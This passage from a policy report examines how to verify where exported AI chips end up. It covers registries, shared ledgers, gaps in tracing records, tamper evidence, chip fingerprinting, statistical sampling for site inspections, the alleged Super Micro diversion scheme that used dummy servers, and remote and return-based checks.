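A signed receipt doesn't prove that the chips moved. A buyer can sign for 400 chips that are still in the seller's warehouse, or that a courier has already taken somewhere else. A registry should therefore treat the receipt as a claim to be checked against a carrier's delivery record or an inspection.

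Signatures also don't prove that the signer is the real owner. Hsu, the Houston buyer in Operation Gatekeeper, could have signed every transfer correctly. Even in the FIDO Alliance's scheme, the "owner" is whoever has the right to connect the device, who may not be the legal owner.

The registry also would not show a private agreement between the parties. A data-centre company could sign for its chips, keep them in place and promise all their computing power to a customer in China. Since the November 2026 rule, that arrangement may need a licence, but the registry would have no chip transfer to record.

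### Whether a shared ledger would help

Some proposals would put a chip registry on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of and add to under shared rules. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions one that would use a blockchain to give chips serial numbers for a global registry.

Signatures alone don't prevent a reseller from signing the same chip over to one buyer on Monday and another on Tuesday, leaving both with valid signatures. A ledger that records all transfers in one agreed order makes it possible to determine which one counts. The ledger can be a blockchain or an ordinary database run by someone everyone trusts.

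BIS is the obvious keeper of the registry for American export controls, and a blockchain would add cost and little else. The case for a blockchain is stronger under a scheme like Shavit's, where the United States and China might both rely on the registry but neither would accept the other as its keeper. If both countries held copies, neither government could quietly delete an entry. A cheaper protection is for the keeper to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list each day, so that any company holding its own records could detect a later alteration.

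As with NIST's linked records, neither method guarantees that an entry is true. If many companies held copies of a blockchain, competitors would also see who had bought what unless the entries were encrypted.

### Five handovers

Suppose a chip passes from its designer to a server builder, a distributor, a reseller, a data-centre owner and finally a second owner. If the companies record each of these five handovers 95 percent of the time, independently of one another, about 77 percent of chips (0.95<sup>5</sup>) would have a complete history. To raise that share to 95 percent, the companies would have to record about 99 percent of handovers.

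Gaps in real records are unlikely to be spread evenly. A large distributor may record nearly all its sales while a small reseller misses a quarter of them. Diverted chips will be more common in unrecorded sales than in recorded ones, because smugglers have a reason to leave sales out, while honest companies forget them at random.

If smugglers diverted 400 of the 10,000 chips, always at the last handover, and never recorded it, all 400 would have a gap in their records. About 2,170 of the 9,600 lawful chips would also have a gap because someone forgot to record a handover. About one in six chips with a gap would then be a diverted chip, compared with one in 25 overall, so a gap would be a useful lead even though most chips with one are lawful.

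Checkers can narrow the search further by looking at where the gap falls in a chip's history. Most innocent gaps come before the last handover. A later holder's report reveals them, and the registry still lists the right current holder. The registry lists the wrong holder only when the last handover is missing, which is the case for 480 lawful chips (5 percent of 9,600) and all 400 diverted ones. If a checker asks the listed holder for a chip and the holder can't produce it, there is a 45 percent chance that it was diverted.

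These odds depend on smugglers leaving the entry blank. If they file a false one, such as a sale to a front company, the history looks complete. The table assumes that smugglers who decide to file a false entry never forget to do so.

| What smugglers record | Diverted chips with a gap | All chips with a gap | Diverted share of chips with a gap | Diverted chips that look complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
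| Nothing | 400 | 2,572 | 16 percent | 0 |
| False entries for half the diverted chips | 237 | 2,409 | 10 percent | 163 |
| False entries for all of them | 74 | 2,246 | 3 percent | 326 |

In the last row, a chip with a gap in its record is slightly less likely than average to have been diverted, so an investigator who looked only at gaps would be searching among the wrong chips. But a false entry has to name a holder, which gives the checker an address to visit.

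### What tracing has done for medicines

American prescription medicines provide a real-world test of tracking individual items through many sellers. Under the Drug Supply Chain Security Act of 2013, each package has its own identifier, and the companies that trade it must pass on its details electronically. Outsourced Pharma (2023) describes the law's final stage, in which companies must also be able to gather and produce those details promptly when asked to trace a package. The Food and Drug Administration oversaw 20 industry-led pilot projects in 2019 and 2020 to prepare for that stage.

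The system has no central registry, so each company keeps its own records and an investigator follows a package by asking one company after another. The system also covers returned goods, which are the nearest equivalent to a repaired chip going back on sale. NABP (2025), the association of American pharmacy regulators, says that wholesalers may accept a return only with its transaction data and must verify the serial number to resell it.

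There is evidence that this works, but only from individual cases. In February 2025 an inspector for the Arkansas pharmacy board used Pulse, NABP's verification tool, to confirm that a package of the diabetes drug Ozempic was counterfeit, and the board immediately suspended the distributor's licence (Partnership for Safe Medicines' *FDA Alert*). That April the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, told the FDA about several hundred more fakes. The FDA seized them six days later and published the lot number and the first eight digits of the serial numbers so that any pharmacy could check its shelves.

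Fakes still reached the legitimate supply chain. The FDA (2025) reported seizing thousands of counterfeit units in December 2023, before most of the electronic rules applied, and dozens more in late 2025. The latest batch had a genuine lot number, so the FDA told pharmacists to check the position of the text on the label. The seizures became smaller, but three cases are too few to show that tracing was the reason.

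The closest parallel to chip diversion is a case about HIV drugs. According to the Justice Department, the owners of the wholesaler Safe Chain Solutions bought black-market medicines, including more than $42 million worth from a single supplier, and resold them with falsified paperwork that hid their origin. Pharmacies complained repeatedly that bottles were dirty, tampered with or contained the wrong drug. A jury convicted the owners in October 2025, and they received long prison sentences in March 2026, which they have appealed. In a related civil suit, the drug maker Gilead accused about 140 companies and individuals of selling fake and diverted medicines with forged tracing documents (Partnership for Safe Medicines).

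A chip registry would not get the kind of complaints that pharmacies made in the Safe Chain case, because a data centre in China that receives a smuggled H100 has no reason to complain, unlike a pharmacist who receives a dirty bottle. Regulators would also lack the penalty that worked in Arkansas, suspending a wholesaler's licence, because American law requires medicine wholesalers to have a licence but lets anyone resell servers. A rule that chip sellers may deal only with registered resellers would copy the part of the medicines system that has the strongest effect. *A Wrinkle in the Supply Chain*, published on JD Supra, reports that the FDA's first inspection findings against a pharmacy under the tracing law, in 2026, concerned the same duty to deal only with authorised partners.

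Tracing medicines also took much longer than Congress planned. The final stage was due in November 2023, ten years after the law passed, but the FDA exempted companies from parts of it beyond that date. According to *Closing the DSCSA Investigation Gap* by The FDA Group, a private consultancy, the exemptions have now ended for manufacturers, wholesalers and larger pharmacies. Small pharmacies have until 27 November 2027, while the FDA studies whether they can manage electronic tracing (NCPA's *FDA surveying feasibility of DSCSA electronic tracking for small dispensers* (2026)). A chip registry would have far fewer items to follow, but its small resellers could also need extra time.

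### Cost, privacy and foreign governments

CNAS estimated that a pilot registry would cost BIS less than $1 million, most of it to set up the list. A full programme with random checks would cost about $11 million a year, including $9.9 million for 33 staff. That is about 2.4 percent of the $450 million the Trump administration requested for BIS for 2027, though Avellar and Grunewald think even that budget would leave the agency short of resources. The estimate excludes the time companies would spend on reports. Shavit expects data-centre operators, who buy most AI chips, to manage the reporting easily, since they are large organisations that can already track their equipment.

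The usual way to lower the burden is to exempt small buyers. CNAS suggested exempting purchases of eight chips (one server) or fewer, as long as these sales stayed a small part of the market. But in one of the two smuggling routes CNAS simulated, shell companies buy modest quantities from resellers. A safer exemption would free small buyers from inspections but still require the seller to report the sale, so that BIS could see when ten small buyers shared an address.

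Sastry and colleagues worry that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse the registry they propose, which would record who owns computing power, and they want this concern addressed before any government commits to one. They reply that governments already track many transactions (American businesses must report cash payments above $10,000) and that a registry could cover only the chips or quantities that involve few individuals. This answers the concern about private citizens fairly well but does less for companies, whose entries would reveal how much computing power they had and where. A thief or a foreign intelligence service would value the complete list. BIS could store company names separately from chip identities and log every search that joined them, but some official would still need to be able to make that search.

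Foreign cooperation is the hardest of the three. Avellar and Grunewald accept that some governments and re-exporters may never agree to report, which would leave the registry weakest on the routes that smugglers use. CNAS proposed that exporters write into their contracts that buyers must get any necessary BIS licence before reselling. It also proposed that the United States help countries such as Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates run their own checks on end users, perhaps in return for trade concessions. The contract terms can influence buyers who want more chips later, but they do little to stop a shell company that plans to buy only once.

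BIS has more leverage than it did when CNAS wrote, because the November 2026 rule requires licences for countries such as Malaysia and Singapore. BIS could make registry reports a condition of those licences and refuse new licences to companies that stopped reporting. For the American-owned companies that the rule exempts, sellers file reports instead, and BIS would need to add chip identities to those reports.

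## When labels, boards or keys are tampered with

A chip registry ties each entry to an identifier, such as a serial number or a device key. If someone alters the identifier, the entry can look correct while the chip it describes is somewhere else. Someone can alter one identifier and leave the others intact, so how much a checker can still learn depends on which one changed.

### Labels

Labels are the easiest identifiers to alter. The relabelling that the Department of Justice alleges in Operation Gatekeeper would not have changed the device keys inside the chips, so an investigator who seized a relabelled H100 could still power it on and identify it. The new label, however, was meant to avoid giving investigators a reason to check.

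Moving a label does more damage than removing it. An inspector who finds a server without a label knows that something is missing, but one who finds a moved sticker that matches the invoice records the server as present. In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026) alleges that two people put labels and serial-number stickers on replica servers before a government inspection. The evidence came from surveillance cameras that had recorded the work, rather than from the labels.

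Intact labels can be valuable for the same reason. On 30 November 2026 Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server builder, said that a server found in Shanghai with banned Nvidia chips had gone to Malaysia (TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026)). A builder can normally match a server to a shipment only if some identifier is still intact.

### Boards

A chip can also end up on a different circuit board. Gamers Nexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China salvaging silicon parts from the dead boards of banned Nvidia processors. When a chip is moved to another board, its device key still works because the key is in the die, but the record of which board the chip is on becomes wrong.

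Suppose a server builder recorded chip 17 on a board that now carries chip 52. An investigator who reads only the board number will trace chip 17, which may have gone to a recycler years ago. Reading the chip's key as well reveals the mismatch and leads to the last recorded holder of chip 52. This works only if the builder recorded the original pairing.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests component pairing as a defence. Paired parts compare identifiers and work only in combinations the maker has approved. The paper cites reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Pairing would also obstruct honest repairers, so the maker would need a way to approve new combinations. Each approval could then go into the registry as a record of the repair.

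### Keys

Copying a device key is much harder than moving a sticker, but more misleading. O'Gara and colleagues explain that if a chip's owner could read its private key and load it onto a second chip, the second could respond in place of the first. The signature would be valid and the certificate genuine, so the reply would pass every attestation check that depends on the key.

Nvidia's Confidential Compute, the set of security features behind attestation, is not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip, according to Nvidia documentation cited in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026). Tee and Happel conclude that such people could potentially extract the keys. Because each H100 has its own key, an attacker would have to repeat the work for every chip.

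A checker who keeps every reply might notice replies with the same identity coming from two places, and Nvidia could then revoke the certificate. The checker won't see this conflict if only one of the two chips ever responds.

### Evidence of tampering and resistance to it

Designers can try to prevent tampering or reveal it. O'Gara and colleagues call a measure tamper-resistant if it makes tampering too expensive for some attackers but not all, and tamper-proof if no relevant attacker could succeed. A tamper-evident measure lets an inspector notice an attack quickly and cheaply but does not prevent it. A tamper-respondent measure detects tampering and responds, for example by deleting a key when someone opens the enclosure.

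The most useful protection against tampering depends on whether the attacker minds getting caught. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish covert attackers, who spend heavily but want to avoid discovery, from open attackers, who don't care if they are discovered. A data-centre company that wants to keep buying chips would be a covert attacker. A buyer in Shanghai who already has a smuggled H100 would be an open one, and no inspector will see the marks on that chip. Tamper evidence therefore protects the record only for chips that an inspector can still reach. Other chips need tamper resistance or an automatic response to tampering.

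*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that the chip security features its checks rely on must at least be tamper-evident. Tamper evidence adds assurance only if someone examines the chip, and the paper says inspectors would have to make random visits to look for tampering unless the chips were also tamper-proof.

Stronger tamper protection is difficult to fit to AI chips. According to O'Gara and colleagues, much hardware security research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, whereas an AI chip draws hundreds of watts and any enclosure has to let the heat out. Electronic sensors may also stop working when the power is off, including during shipping, when many diversions happen. Designers can power the sensors with batteries, or they can derive the chip's key from tiny manufacturing variations in the enclosure, so that damaging the enclosure makes the key impossible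 to recover.

### Seals and enclosures in nuclear safeguards

Nuclear inspectors have used tamper-evident devices for decades to keep track of material they can't watch all the time. The devices protect what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calls "continuity of knowledge". If an inspector measures the contents of a container, seals it, and finds the seal undisturbed a year later, the inspector doesn't need to measure the contents again.

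The traditional IAEA seal, in use since the 1960s, is a small copper and brass capsule that closes a loop of wire. Inspectors cut the wire and take the seal to headquarters in Vienna to check the markings inside. The seal that replaces it has patterns etched into its parts that are meant to be impossible to copy without detection, and inspectors check them on the spot with a handheld reader. According to the IAEA, the reader also records where, when and by whom each seal was attached and checked. The agency verified 27,900 seals in 2021.

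A seal shows only whether someone used the opening it closes, so a seal on a door gives no evidence of entry through the wall (Smartt and Gastelum, 2015, *Tamper-Indicating Enclosures, A Current Survey*). Tamper-indicating enclosures use materials or sensors that show a breach anywhere on the surface. The IAEA's glossary requires inspectors to examine the container, the attachment and the seal before they accept that no tampering has occurred.

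A broken seal is also weaker evidence of tampering than it seems, because someone may have broken it by accident or in an emergency. Smartt and Gastelum warn that ordinary work in an industrial plant can scratch or damage an enclosure. The IAEA does not treat an anomaly as proof that nuclear material is missing, and its inspectors verify the material itself to find out. Where they can't do that, the uncertainty persists, as in Iran, where the agency reported a "loss of continuity of knowledge" in February 2026 (PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*).

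Seals would suit chips in storage or transit, which nobody needs to touch, but they would work badly in a running data centre. A site with 100,000 chips has about 12,500 servers, so sealing each server would take almost half as many seals as the IAEA verified worldwide in 2021. At the failure rates in the two studies cited earlier, technicians would replace between 450 and 5,000 chips a year, and nearly every replacement would break a seal for an innocent reason. Sealing the spare chips in their storeroom would be more practical, because they are few and stay untouched until a technician needs one.

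### Recognising a chip by its physical traits

A hardware fingerprint identifies a chip by measurable differences from manufacturing, so there is no stored secret to copy. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) used small speed differences between a graphics processor's internal units to tell otherwise identical devices apart, and presented this as a way for websites to track visitors.

Later work has applied the idea to data-centre processors. *Non-Uniform L2 Cache Latency Across the Streaming Multiprocessors of an NVIDIA L40* (2026) measured how long each of a processor's 142 active computing blocks took to reach shared memory. Two L40s averaged 277.5 and 277.8 clock cycles, but the pattern across the blocks differed so much that a classifier told them apart every time. This shows that such differences exist, but a sample of two is far too small to show that every chip is unique.

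Some checks can identify a chip's model but not the individual chip. The check in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) relies on rounding differences in arithmetic, which are the same for every chip of one model. An operator who replaced 400 H100s with 400 other H100s would therefore pass.

Tee and Happel designed their fingerprint to replace the device key in remote location checks. Tee carried out the work on a research fellowship, and Happel works at TamperSec, a hardware-security company. Their scheme has two phases:

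1. Before a chip is sold, the registrar runs a test program on it many times, with a different random number, or seed, for each fingerprint, and stores the results.
2. Later, a server sends the chip one of those seeds. The chip runs the program and returns the result, and the server compares it with the stored fingerprint.

The program makes the chip's computing blocks race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip. The seed changes the conditions of the race, so an answer to an earlier seed doesn't work for a new one.

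Tee and Happel tested this on 24 Nvidia H200s rented through a cloud marketplace. They ran the program ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds each. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the stored record and two as later checks. Matching each check to the closest stored fingerprint identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match of two runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 98.5 to 100 percent. In a separate test of 8 chips with 16 seeds, different seeds produced clearly different fingerprints.

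The result is promising, but the test was easier than a real inspection. The program always picked the closest of 24 known chips. An inspector looking for a swap needs to know whether a chip is the one on the list, and the replacement may never have been registered. The check would then need a cut-off distance beyond which it reports no match. The published distances show good separation between chips, though Tee and Happel note that runs on the same chip occasionally vary widely. A fleet of 100,000 would also contain many more near-matches than a group of 24.

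The second uncertainty is whether a fingerprint stays the same over time. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that it does after transport, after a restart or across a range of temperatures, and they did not compare chips before and after repair. *Extending Silicon Lifetime* (2025), a review of how circuits wear out, reports that ageing makes identifiers based on manufacturing variation less reliable. One design it covers cut the ageing effect by 37 percent, but that was a purpose-built circuit, whereas Tee and Happel measure chips as Nvidia sells them. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) found that a different kind of fingerprint hardly changed under heavy load, but that test was much shorter than three years in a rack.

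The scheme's security is also unsettled. It fails if someone can calculate a chip's answer in time without having the chip, and Tee and Happel expect that it would take several rounds of deliberate attack to find out whether anyone can. They suggest developing many test programs and holding some back. Each program must also take the same time on every run, because the server uses the total delay to judge distance. A 1 percent variation in 2.9 seconds is 29 milliseconds, in which light travels about 8,700 kilometres.

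*CPU-Auth* (2026) describes hardware fingerprints in general as less secure than a dedicated component that guards a key, but cheaper and easier to deploy widely. A fingerprint is therefore more convincing as a second check on the key than as a substitute for it. Chips already sold have no fingerprint on file, and a registrar who took one now could vouch for the chip only from that date.

### False alarms in a large fleet

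Any check of a chip's physical condition will sometimes flag one that nobody has tampered with. In a fleet of 100,000 genuine chips, a check that wrongly flags 0.1 percent produces 100 false alarms per run, or 1,200 a year if the operator runs it monthly.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how many chips have been swapped. If there are *G* genuine chips and *T* swapped ones, and the check flags a share *f* of the genuine chips and a share *d* of the swapped ones, the share of alarms that are real is *dT* / (*dT* + *fG*). Suppose the check catches 90 percent of swapped chips and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of genuine ones. With 50 swapped chips among 100,000 genuine ones, it flags 45 swapped chips and 100 genuine ones, so 31 percent of alarms are real. The share rises to 78 percent with 400 swapped chips and falls to 8 percent with 10. An alarm is more likely to be real at a site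 with other warning signs, so it deserves a different response there.

Tee and Happel's test can't yet show that fingerprinting would reach an error rate of 0.1 percent. At the lower end of their confidence interval, the error rate would be 1.5 percent, or 1,500 false alarms in a single round.

Repeating the check helps if the errors are random. Of 100 genuine chips flagged once, a second check with the same 0.1 percent error rate would flag 0.1 on average. If the cause is ageing or a hot corner of the building, the same 100 chips may fail every time, and only a different kind of check can clear them. The IAEA generally sets the false-alarm probability in its nuclear accounting at a small value such as 1 percent. That is manageable for a test on a whole facility's accounts, but testing 100,000 genuine chips individually at that rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms.

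False alarms do more harm when they trigger an automatic response. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alerts from tamper-responsive enclosures could disrupt training in a cluster of thousands of chips. If a false alert caused an enclosure to erase the device key, the chip would also lose its identity, even though it had never left its rack.

### What each alteration does to the record

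| Alteration | What still identifies the original chip | Possible trace | Result if the checker relies on that layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone removes a label | Board number and device key | Missing or unfamiliar label | An item that is not on the list |
| Someone moves a label to another machine | Board number and device key | Label and key no longer agree | A match |
| Someone moves a chip to another board | Device key | Board number and key no longer agree | A match, for the wrong chip |
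| Someone copies a key to another chip | Fingerprint, if anyone registered one | Damage to the original chip; one identity in two places | A valid reply |
| Someone opens a sealed server | All identifiers, unless someone altered them too | Broken seal | A warning, with no indication of what happened inside |

Checking a label or seal is enough to reveal that it has been removed or broken. The other three alterations pass a check of the layer they affect, and a checker can detect a moved label or chip only by comparing that layer with another. An inspector in the building can do this by reading the label, the board number and the key on one machine, provided the builder's records link all three.

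A remote checker usually receives only the signed reply, and a chip with a copied key can sign it as well as the original chip can. A fingerprint registered before the sale could distinguish the two chips, but Tee and Happel did not test theirs against deliberate deception.

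## Counting and inspecting chips at the data centre

A site visit is the most direct way to find out whether exported chips are still where they should be, because the inspector can compare all of a server's identifiers. But visits are slow and expensive, and they can fail badly if the inspector checks only the outside of the machines.

### What an inspector does on site

Avellar and Grunewald set out a procedure that BIS officers or private auditors could follow.

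1. Before the visit, the company sends its export licence, its end-use statement, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the logs of the chips' arrival. It also names everyone who will accompany the inspector.
2. On arrival, the inspector checks those people's credentials against the ones the company sent.
3. The inspector counts the chips, reads the serial numbers of a random sample, and compares them with the list and with the operator's own equipment database.
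4. The inspector makes sure that the equipment works, and examines labels and stickers for signs of tampering.
5. The inspector photographs the equipment with a camera that records the time and place, and copies the matching inventory records.
6. The inspector writes a report listing the serial numbers checked, any discrepancies and the operator's explanations. BIS can use it to decide on a follow-up visit or a licence renewal.

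Serial numbers are quick to check but can be forged, so the two researchers suggest checking them first and then confirming the result by attestation from a powered-on chip, which takes longer.

Every step of an inspection after the first depends on a list of the chips that should be at the site, and often nobody is required to keep one. BIS has the quantities in licence applications and export filings, but these cover everything a company has ever received, including chips that have since failed or moved. Only operators with Data Center Validated End User status must keep inventory logs. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could extend this requirement to other operators.

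Checking chips against old shipping records would produce false leads. Suppose an operator received 10,000 chips three years ago and has replaced the ones that failed. If an inspector picked 59 chips from the shipping list, about one would be missing because of a routine replacement at the Illinois study's rate of 0.45 percent a year, and eight or nine at the failure rate of 5 percent a year that CNAS estimated. Without a good log of replacements, the operator would find it hard to show that those chips had not been smuggled.

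Even a rough estimate of the total number of chips can help. If a company has bought more chips than its building could hold, an inspector has good reason to suspect a violation without seeing any serial numbers.

### How many chips to check

Nobody needs to check every chip. Let *N* be the number of chips on the list, *d* the number that are missing and *n* the number the inspector picks at random. The chance that the sample includes at least one missing chip is:

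P(detect) = 1 − C(*N* − *d*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The top of the fraction is the number of samples that contain only chips that are present, and the bottom is the number of all possible samples, so the fraction is the chance that the inspector does not notice that any chips are missing. With 20 chips, one of them missing, and a sample of five, there are 15,504 possible samples, of which 11,628 leave out the missing chip, so the inspector has a 25 percent chance of detecting that it is missing.

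If 5 percent of the chips are missing at a site with 10,000, a random sample of 59 has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing chip. If only 1 percent are missing, the inspector needs a sample of about 300 for the same chance. The size of the site hardly matters, so sampling suits large data centres well. With 5 percent missing, a sample of 59 has a 95.6 percent chance of finding a missing chip at a site with 1,000 chips and a 95.2 percent chance at one with 100,000.

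Finding every chip in a sample rules out only large losses. An operator that had lost 100 of its 10,000 chips would pass a 59-chip check more than half the time.

The formula also assumes that the inspector picks chips from the list and asks the operator to produce them. Picking machines from the racks instead can reveal unlisted chips but not missing ones. Each chip also has to be picked at random individually, not as part of a server. Diverted chips often leave in complete servers, so after one chip in a server has been checked, checking the other seven adds little information. If whole servers are missing, checking all 64 chips in eight randomly chosen servers detects a 5 percent loss only about 34 percent of the time.

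Missing chips are harder to detect if somebody has put substitutes in their place. If a substitute passes the check four times in five, the check detects only one in five of the missing chips sampled. A 5 percent loss is then as hard to find as a 1 percent loss without substitutes, and the 59-chip sample detects it only about 45 percent of the time.

| Chance that a substitute passes | Chance of detection with 59 chips | Sample needed for a 95 percent chance |
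|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 percent | 59 |
| 50 percent | 78 percent | 119 |
| 80 percent | 45 percent | 299 |
| 95 percent | 14 percent | 1,197 |
| 100 percent | 0 | No sample is large enough |

The table assumes a large site with 5 percent of its chips missing. An inspector with a spare day would usually gain more by using a better test on each chip than by sampling more chips.

### The Super Micro case

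In the Super Micro case, prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over a scheme that allegedly relied on substitutes. They are Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded the company and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The account that follows is the prosecutors', and no jury has heard it yet.

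According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company (Company-1 in the indictment) to order servers as if for the company's own use. Super Micro assembled many of the servers in the United States and sent them to its facilities in Taiwan, which delivered them to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China. Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth went to China between late April and mid-May 2025, and nobody involved had a licence.

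Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. Prosecutors also claim that one company auditor was away from the site during an inspection, enjoying himself at Company-1's expense, according to The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war*.

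For an audit by Super Micro in August 2025, the group allegedly filled a rented warehouse with "dummy" servers, non-working replicas of the company's products. The real servers had already gone to China. Prosecutors say the group staged thousands of dummy servers over the course of the scheme.

In December 2025 the Commerce Department carried out a post-shipment verification, a visit to check that exported goods are where the buyer said they would be. Some of the same replicas were there. Surveillance footage shows people, allegedly Sun and another broker, relabelling the replicas before the visit. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that the indictment accuses Sun of making false statements to the Commerce officer. Avellar and Grunewald, who also draw on the indictment, write that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local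 law firm during the inspection.

In its announcement, the Justice Department describes the December staging as an attempt to pass the inspection but doesn't say what the officer concluded. The August audit probably didn't expose the replicas, since the group allegedly reused some of them four months later.

Liaw and Sun both pleaded not guilty at first. Tom's Hardware reported that the court released Liaw on a $5 million bond and set the trial for 2 November 2026. In June Liaw's lawyer told the court that a grand jury had subpoenaed Super Micro and that the company's response might contain documents useful to the defence. The judge postponed the trial to March 2027, as Rubenfeld (2026) reported in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*.

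On 8 October 2026 Sun changed his plea and admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and obstruct justice. Constantin reports that Sun made a deal with prosecutors and that the court will sentence him in September 2027. Sun's plea doesn't establish the charges against the others, and Liaw still denies them.

The Justice Department then widened the case. The December indictment that names Megaspeed replaces the one from March, according to the department's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026). It accuses the Chinese executive Shuwei "Sam" Shao of using his companies as a front to hide who the servers were for. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the department said one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile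 and radar systems. Shao and Chang are still at large.

Super Micro is not a defendant, as it pointed out on the day of the first charges (*Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2026). Its chief executive said the accused had deceived the company too. In August 2026 Super Micro said that its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme. Fortune (2026) reports that the company also dismissed some employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking company policy, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American stock-market regulator, has asked it for documents about the customer in the indictment.

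### Why replicas could pass

If the allegations are true, Company-1 had nearly every advantage in these inspections. It rented the warehouse, knew in advance that visitors were coming and could influence who met them. The servers were in boxes, so nobody expected to see them running. The group had prepared the boxes, machines and serial numbers that visitors could look at. A larger sample would not have helped, because an inspection in which every replica passes a label check falls in the last row of the table above.

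Switching on a single machine would have exposed the deception, because a replica that doesn't work can't sign an attestation reply. A warehouse may not have the power or cooling to run many AI servers at once, but an inspector needs to test only a few, and can run them one at a time or take them to a site that has the equipment. Avellar and Grunewald draw on the case to recommend that inspectors physically test that equipment works, look for moved stickers, and check each representative's identity against credentials sent beforehand. The identity check might have caught the supposed legal assistant.

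Inspectors could also have checked the purchases against the electricity supply, without relying on the servers they were shown. If an eight-chip server cost about $300,000, $2.5 billion would have bought about 8,300 servers containing 67,000 chips. At the H100's maximum of 700 watts each, the chips would draw about 47 megawatts, before cooling. A data centre of that size needs a large electricity connection, and the utility has records of it. The landlords named on the leases could have confirmed whether the leases were genuine. AI servers also lose value quickly, so an honest buyer who had been ordering since 2024 would have had most of them running by December 2025, and a warehouse full of sealed boxes should have been enough to raise questions.

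Even a perfect inspection in August 2025 would have come too late to stop the $510 million worth of servers that prosecutors say had left by mid-May. It could have stopped later sales to Company-1 and revealed the fraud to investigators several months earlier. To prevent the first losses, someone would have had to visit soon after the first large delivery and hold back the next delivery until the visit was complete.

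### Inspecting by video

Video lets an auditor look at a site without travelling to it. Avellar and Grunewald describe two forms. In a remote video inspection, the auditor can connect to fixed cameras pointed at the chips. In a directed walkthrough, an employee carries a camera around the building and follows the auditor's instructions.

Fixed cameras have worked in arms control. The IAEA watches nuclear material with cameras in tamper-indicating housings, and United Nations inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled cameras at missile-engine test stands. Each camera watching chips would hold a cryptographic certificate proving which device took its pictures, and would stamp them with the time and location. Each would also be in view of at least one other, so anyone who blocked or moved a camera would be recorded. The IAEA's cameras are not for sale. The two researchers found one commercial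 model that seems suitable, though they could not confirm that it stamps its pictures the way they want.

Fixed cameras are useful mainly because they cover the time between visits, as the IAEA's seals do. The Super Micro evidence supports this, since the most damaging recording described in the indictment shows preparations for the inspection, not the inspection itself. But cameras have to be in place from the start, and they can't show whether the machines were genuine when they arrived. When technicians carry a chip out during a repair, somebody would also have to match it to an entry in the log.

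A video walkthrough needs no permanent equipment, so it suits sites where fixed cameras aren't practical or where another check has raised a doubt. The auditor asks an employee to show the outside of the building, the server rooms and particular racks, and to open servers and show the serial numbers of a random sample. To prove the video is live, the employee might hold up a code the auditor has just supplied.

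Both methods have to cope with AI tools that can generate convincing video in real time. The proposed safeguards are encrypted streams that the auditor controls, unscripted requests during the session, and signed time and location data. Fixed cameras could also be paired with laser scanners, an approach from the nuclear field. The scanners monitor a boundary around the guarded items, so a fake picture would also have to match their measurements. The researchers claim only that these safeguards make deception harder.

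Replicas are a problem for video inspection even when the footage is genuine. Video of the labels in Company-1's warehouse would have shown what the Commerce officer saw. A remote auditor can ask staff to switch on a machine and have it answer an attestation request, but a visitor can connect to the machine directly and be surer which one answered.

### Asking for chips back

BIS could also use random return requests, picking serial numbers from a registry and telling each holder to send in those chips for inspection. Avellar and Grunewald suggest 24 to 48 hours' notice, with delivery by an established carrier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS to the nearest American embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff there would verify the chip and send it back. A missing or late chip, or one with signs of tampering, would lead to an investigation or a visit.

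The tight deadline limits how far away the chip can have been when the request arrived, and the carrier's collection record is independent evidence of where it was shipped from. The holder also can't prepare the room where the check happens. In the Super Micro case, Company-1 would have had to hand over working chips that, according to prosecutors, were in China.

Staff who receive the chips would need secure storage and training to recognise a replica or a chip with another chip's serial number. The most reliable method would be to put the chip in a test machine and check its device key, but only a few offices would be equipped to do this at first. The researchers propose starting in places where the risk of diversion is high, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

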